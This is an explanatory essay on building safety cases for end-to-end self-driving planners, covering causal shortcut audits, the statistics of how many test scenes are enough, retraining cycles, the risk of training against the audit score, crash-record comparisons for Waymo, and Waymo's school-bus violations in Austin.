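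Official summaries of the UN rules don't mention causal or counterfactual evidence. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists six parts of the draft template: general driving requirements, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case, and monitoring after release. The list doesn't require counterfactual tests, but a manufacturer could include them in its safety case.

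According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions or to find the root cause of an accident.

### An argument for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that irrelevant objects do not affect whether its planner brakes on the streets where its cars operate. Two terms need definitions before anyone can test this claim.

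An object is irrelevant if a careful driver would drive the same way without it. Road-safety experts should list the irrelevant objects before the audit, so that red lights, waiting pedestrians and trucks that could hide a child are left off. The planner brakes or fails to brake *because of* an object if adding or removing that object alone changes the planned speed by more than a set amount, say 1 m/s above the noise floor.

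| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The training data give the planner little reason to use known shortcuts | Training records: how often each object appears in each context, which inputs were masked, which data each version used | Mailboxes are still rare on main roads |
| 2. Irrelevant objects rarely change the plan | Independent audit on scenes the developer hasn't seen | Removing a parked van raises the planned speed |
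| 3. The planner still brakes for real causes when irrelevant objects are present | Independent audit on scenes with real hazards | Adding a billboard weakens braking for a pedestrian |
| 4. Any remaining changes don't lead to dangerous driving | Closed-loop tests | Small speed changes add up to a hard stop in traffic |
| 5. Real driving resembles the tests | Fleet data | Cars brake without a visible cause more often than the tests predict |

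Sub-claim 3 is easy to overlook. Billboards might be more common on main roads, where experts brake less, so a planner could learn to brake less whenever one is present. On an empty road, removing the billboard would change nothing, because there is no braking to suppress. The fault appears only when a tester adds a billboard to a scene with a pedestrian in the road.

The training records are mainly useful for guiding the audit, and can't replace it because they don't show what the network learned. If scaffolding nearly always appeared beside braking drivers in the training data, the auditor should test how the network responds to scaffolding. The records also provide some evidence about objects the audit didn't cover, since a kind of object that appeared equally often in every context is less likely to have become a shortcut.

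A vision-language-action model's written reasons would support sub-claim 2 only if tests had already shown that its path depends on them.

Closed-loop evidence depends on the simulator. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN template would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For sub-claim 4, this documentation could cover how realistically simulated drivers behind the car react when it brakes without warning.

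### How many scenes are enough?

An audit that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the scenes are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't exclude with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Guo and colleagues' audit of SparseDrive covered 81 frames. A test of that size with no failures would rule out only failure rates above roughly 4%. At two frames per second, a 4% rate would mean nearly 300 failed frames per hour of driving. In a test of n scenes, one failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

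The frames also aren't independent. A planner that ignores a parked van in one frame will probably ignore it half a second later. If each scene supplies m frames, and r is the correlation between frames of the same scene, the number of independent frames is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

The table applies this to 81 frames on the assumption that they come from two scenes of about 40 frames each.

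| Correlation r | Equivalent independent frames | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 17 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 53% |
| 1 | 2 | 77% |

Testing one frame from each of 3,000 places is therefore much better than testing 3,000 frames from a few dozen. With no failures, the 3,000 places would lower the limit to 0.1%.

A failure rate per scene still isn't a rate per hour of driving. Converting it requires fleet data and closed-loop tests:

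dangerous events per hour = encounters per hour × share that change the plan × share of those changes that become dangerous

Suppose the fleet's cars pass 40 parked vans an hour, and an audit of 3,000 independent van scenes finds no failures. Vans then change the plan less than 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 times an hour, or once in 25 hours. Suppose testers also force such changes on the planner in 300 independent closed-loop runs, and none becomes dangerous. That puts the last share below 1%, and the combined limit is one dangerous event in 2,500 hours. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%.)

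The combined limit is 100 times lower than the limit from the audit alone, but it covers only vans. Adding up separate limits for ten equally common kinds of object would give a total limit of one event in 250 hours. A single audit that sampled all ten kinds in the proportions the fleet encounters them would give a tighter limit for the same number of scenes.

### From audit to retraining and back

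A failed audit is the start of a cycle. Here is how it might run for a planner that slows down for parked vans.

1. **Audit.** Testers remove vans from held-out scenes and find that the planned speed rises in some of them.
2. **Diagnose.** They make a placebo edit, to check that the editing itself isn't causing the change. They then remove the van's query but leave the image alone, to see which route the dependence takes. The training records might show that most vans appeared in narrow streets where the expert was already driving slowly.
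3. **Collect data or retrain.** The developer records vans on wide streets, deletes vans from some training scenes, or changes the training method.
4. **Audit again.** Testers use vans and streets that the developer hasn't seen, along with similar objects such as trailers and skips, in case the planner has switched to another correlate. They also test a child stepping out from behind a van, because the planner may have learned to ignore vans altogether.
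5. **Release.** The approval applies only to the version that passed. If the fault remains, the developer can restrict where the cars drive. Waymo took that approach in April 2026, when it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a remedy for a recall, according to NHTSA.
6. **Monitor.** The fleet records unexplained braking, and testers rerun those moments with objects removed. Confirmed failures become test cases for the next version.

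Regulators disagree about how much of this to repeat after every update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one UN paper on AI in vehicles states that retraining produces a new version that must be validated and assessed again, whereas the Netherlands proposed in October to oversee how companies develop and monitor their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. The Dutch approach would be quicker, but a company can follow a good process and still train a planner that relies on a new shortcut. The company's own process should therefore require another audit after each update, even if the regulator doesn't.

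Monitoring needs measures that fit the safety claim. The European Commission tested two warning signs of a crash on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. But neither measure would detect a car braking for a billboard on an empty road. To detect that, the fleet has to record hard braking with nothing in the car's path.

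### Keeping the audit useful as evidence

Since the audit produces a score, a developer might be tempted to add it to the training loss:

loss = imitation loss + μ · audit score

Training a planner to lower its CADET score would almost certainly improve the score, but the score would no longer be good evidence of safety, because training would favour any change that lowers it, whether or not the planner becomes safer. The score is easy to lower without removing a shortcut, because CADET tests objects one at a time and measures each one's influence relative to the largest effect in the scene.

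| Planner | Effect of car ahead | Effect of roadside objects | Highest roadside influence | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 m | Mailbox, 1.2 m | 0.60 | Yes |
| Reacts more strongly to the car ahead | 3 m | Mailbox, 1.2 m | 0.40 | No |
| Spreads the shortcut | 2 m | Mailbox, bin, hedge and gate, 0.3 m each | 0.15 | No |

Roadside objects still move the plan by a total of 1.2 metres in all three planners. The shortcut could also move from the object queries to the front-camera features, which CADET doesn't test.

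The developer can still use the audit's findings, for example by collecting more recordings of vans on wide streets. This changes what the planner learns about vans without rewarding it for a low score. But the scenes that revealed the fault have then influenced training, so the next audit needs new scenes.

Having separate training and audit teams makes it easier to keep the audit independent. The audit team can tell the training team that the planner slows for parked vans, but withhold the test scenes. It can also keep a sealed reserve of scenes and retire any it discloses. It should define failure before it sees the new planner, and use more than one kind of test, such as both image edits and query removal.

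Even new scenes don't solve the problem if the developer can try as often as it likes. A planner that fails in 1% of scenes has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of passing 300 independent scenes without a failure. If the developer trains 20 equally faulty versions and submits each to 300 new scenes, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 0.63

The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including the failures. With 20 attempts, each version would have to pass about 600 scenes to keep the overall chance of a false pass near 5%.

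Separate teams can still share a mistaken assumption. If both teams think that only objects in the car's path matter, neither will notice that the planner has stopped responding to red lights. Outside road-safety experts should therefore decide which objects are irrelevant.

### Could crash records be enough?

One can reasonably doubt that a safety case needs training and audit evidence. Shortcuts matter because they can hurt people, and crash records measure that harm directly. The records come from real roads and include the effects of shortcuts nobody thought to test. If a fleet crashes far less often than human drivers, its planner's slight sensitivity to mailboxes may not matter.

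Waymo's record strongly supports this view. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
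| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so chance can't explain the difference. Results ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

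A car that often brakes for no reason should get hit from behind more often, yet Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did cars with human drivers. If Waymo's cars do brake needlessly, the braking isn't causing enough crashes to cancel out the cars' advantages.

However, front-to-rear crashes fell less than other types of crash. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Much of the gap may come from inattentive drivers behind Waymo's cars, whom no planner can control. Needless braking could also contribute, and the crash totals don't separate these two causes.

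Crash records also arrive too late to justify a release. To show with 95% confidence that a new version has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 3 / 0.21 = 14 million miles without one. Waymo was driving 2 million miles a week in mid-2025, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. At that rate, it would take seven weeks with passengers on board, and a company with a small fleet might need years.

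The comparisons also use all human drivers as the baseline, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver. The IIHS study period included no driverless freeway trips, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo has since issued a recall because its software could let vehicles drive into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

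Crash comparisons are also easy to get wrong. Reuters found that Tesla had compared crashes of its own cars where airbags deployed with a federal count of crashes where a vehicle needed towing, which are often less severe. This inflated Tesla's claimed safety advantage threefold.

Some harm never appears in crash records at all. Sudden stops were the most common cause of injury among people testing automated cars, and the software had often reacted to debris that wasn't there, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarised in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. (Reacting to something that isn't there may be a detection error and not a planner's shortcut.)

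Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. It uses its crash record to check performance afterwards, but doesn't treat that record as sufficient.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a fleet can have a good crash record and still repeatedly break an important safety rule. In Texas, drivers in both directions generally must stop for a school bus that has its signals on while loading or unloading children.

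NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Georgia, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo then identified a software issue that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

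The Austin school district recorded Waymo's 20th violation of the school year on 1 December, two weeks after the company had told it that the problem was fixed, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering the software of 3,067 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), records two more incidents, on 12 and 14 January 2026. By the time the board announced its investigation later that month, the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

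These counts don't give a failure rate, because they don't include the buses for which Waymo's cars stopped correctly. The violations after 17 November show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced the rate, and Waymo may be right that its cars did better than human drivers. Before releasing such a fix, a developer could test it on unseen scenes that differ only in whether the bus's stop arm is out, or only in whether other cars are driving past.

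No public evidence shows that causal confusion was responsible, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. In the 12 January incident, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. An audit of the planner alone would not have caught the assistant's mistake, so Waymo's safety case also needs evidence about how often remote assistants give wrong answers and what the car does when an answer conflicts with its sensor data.
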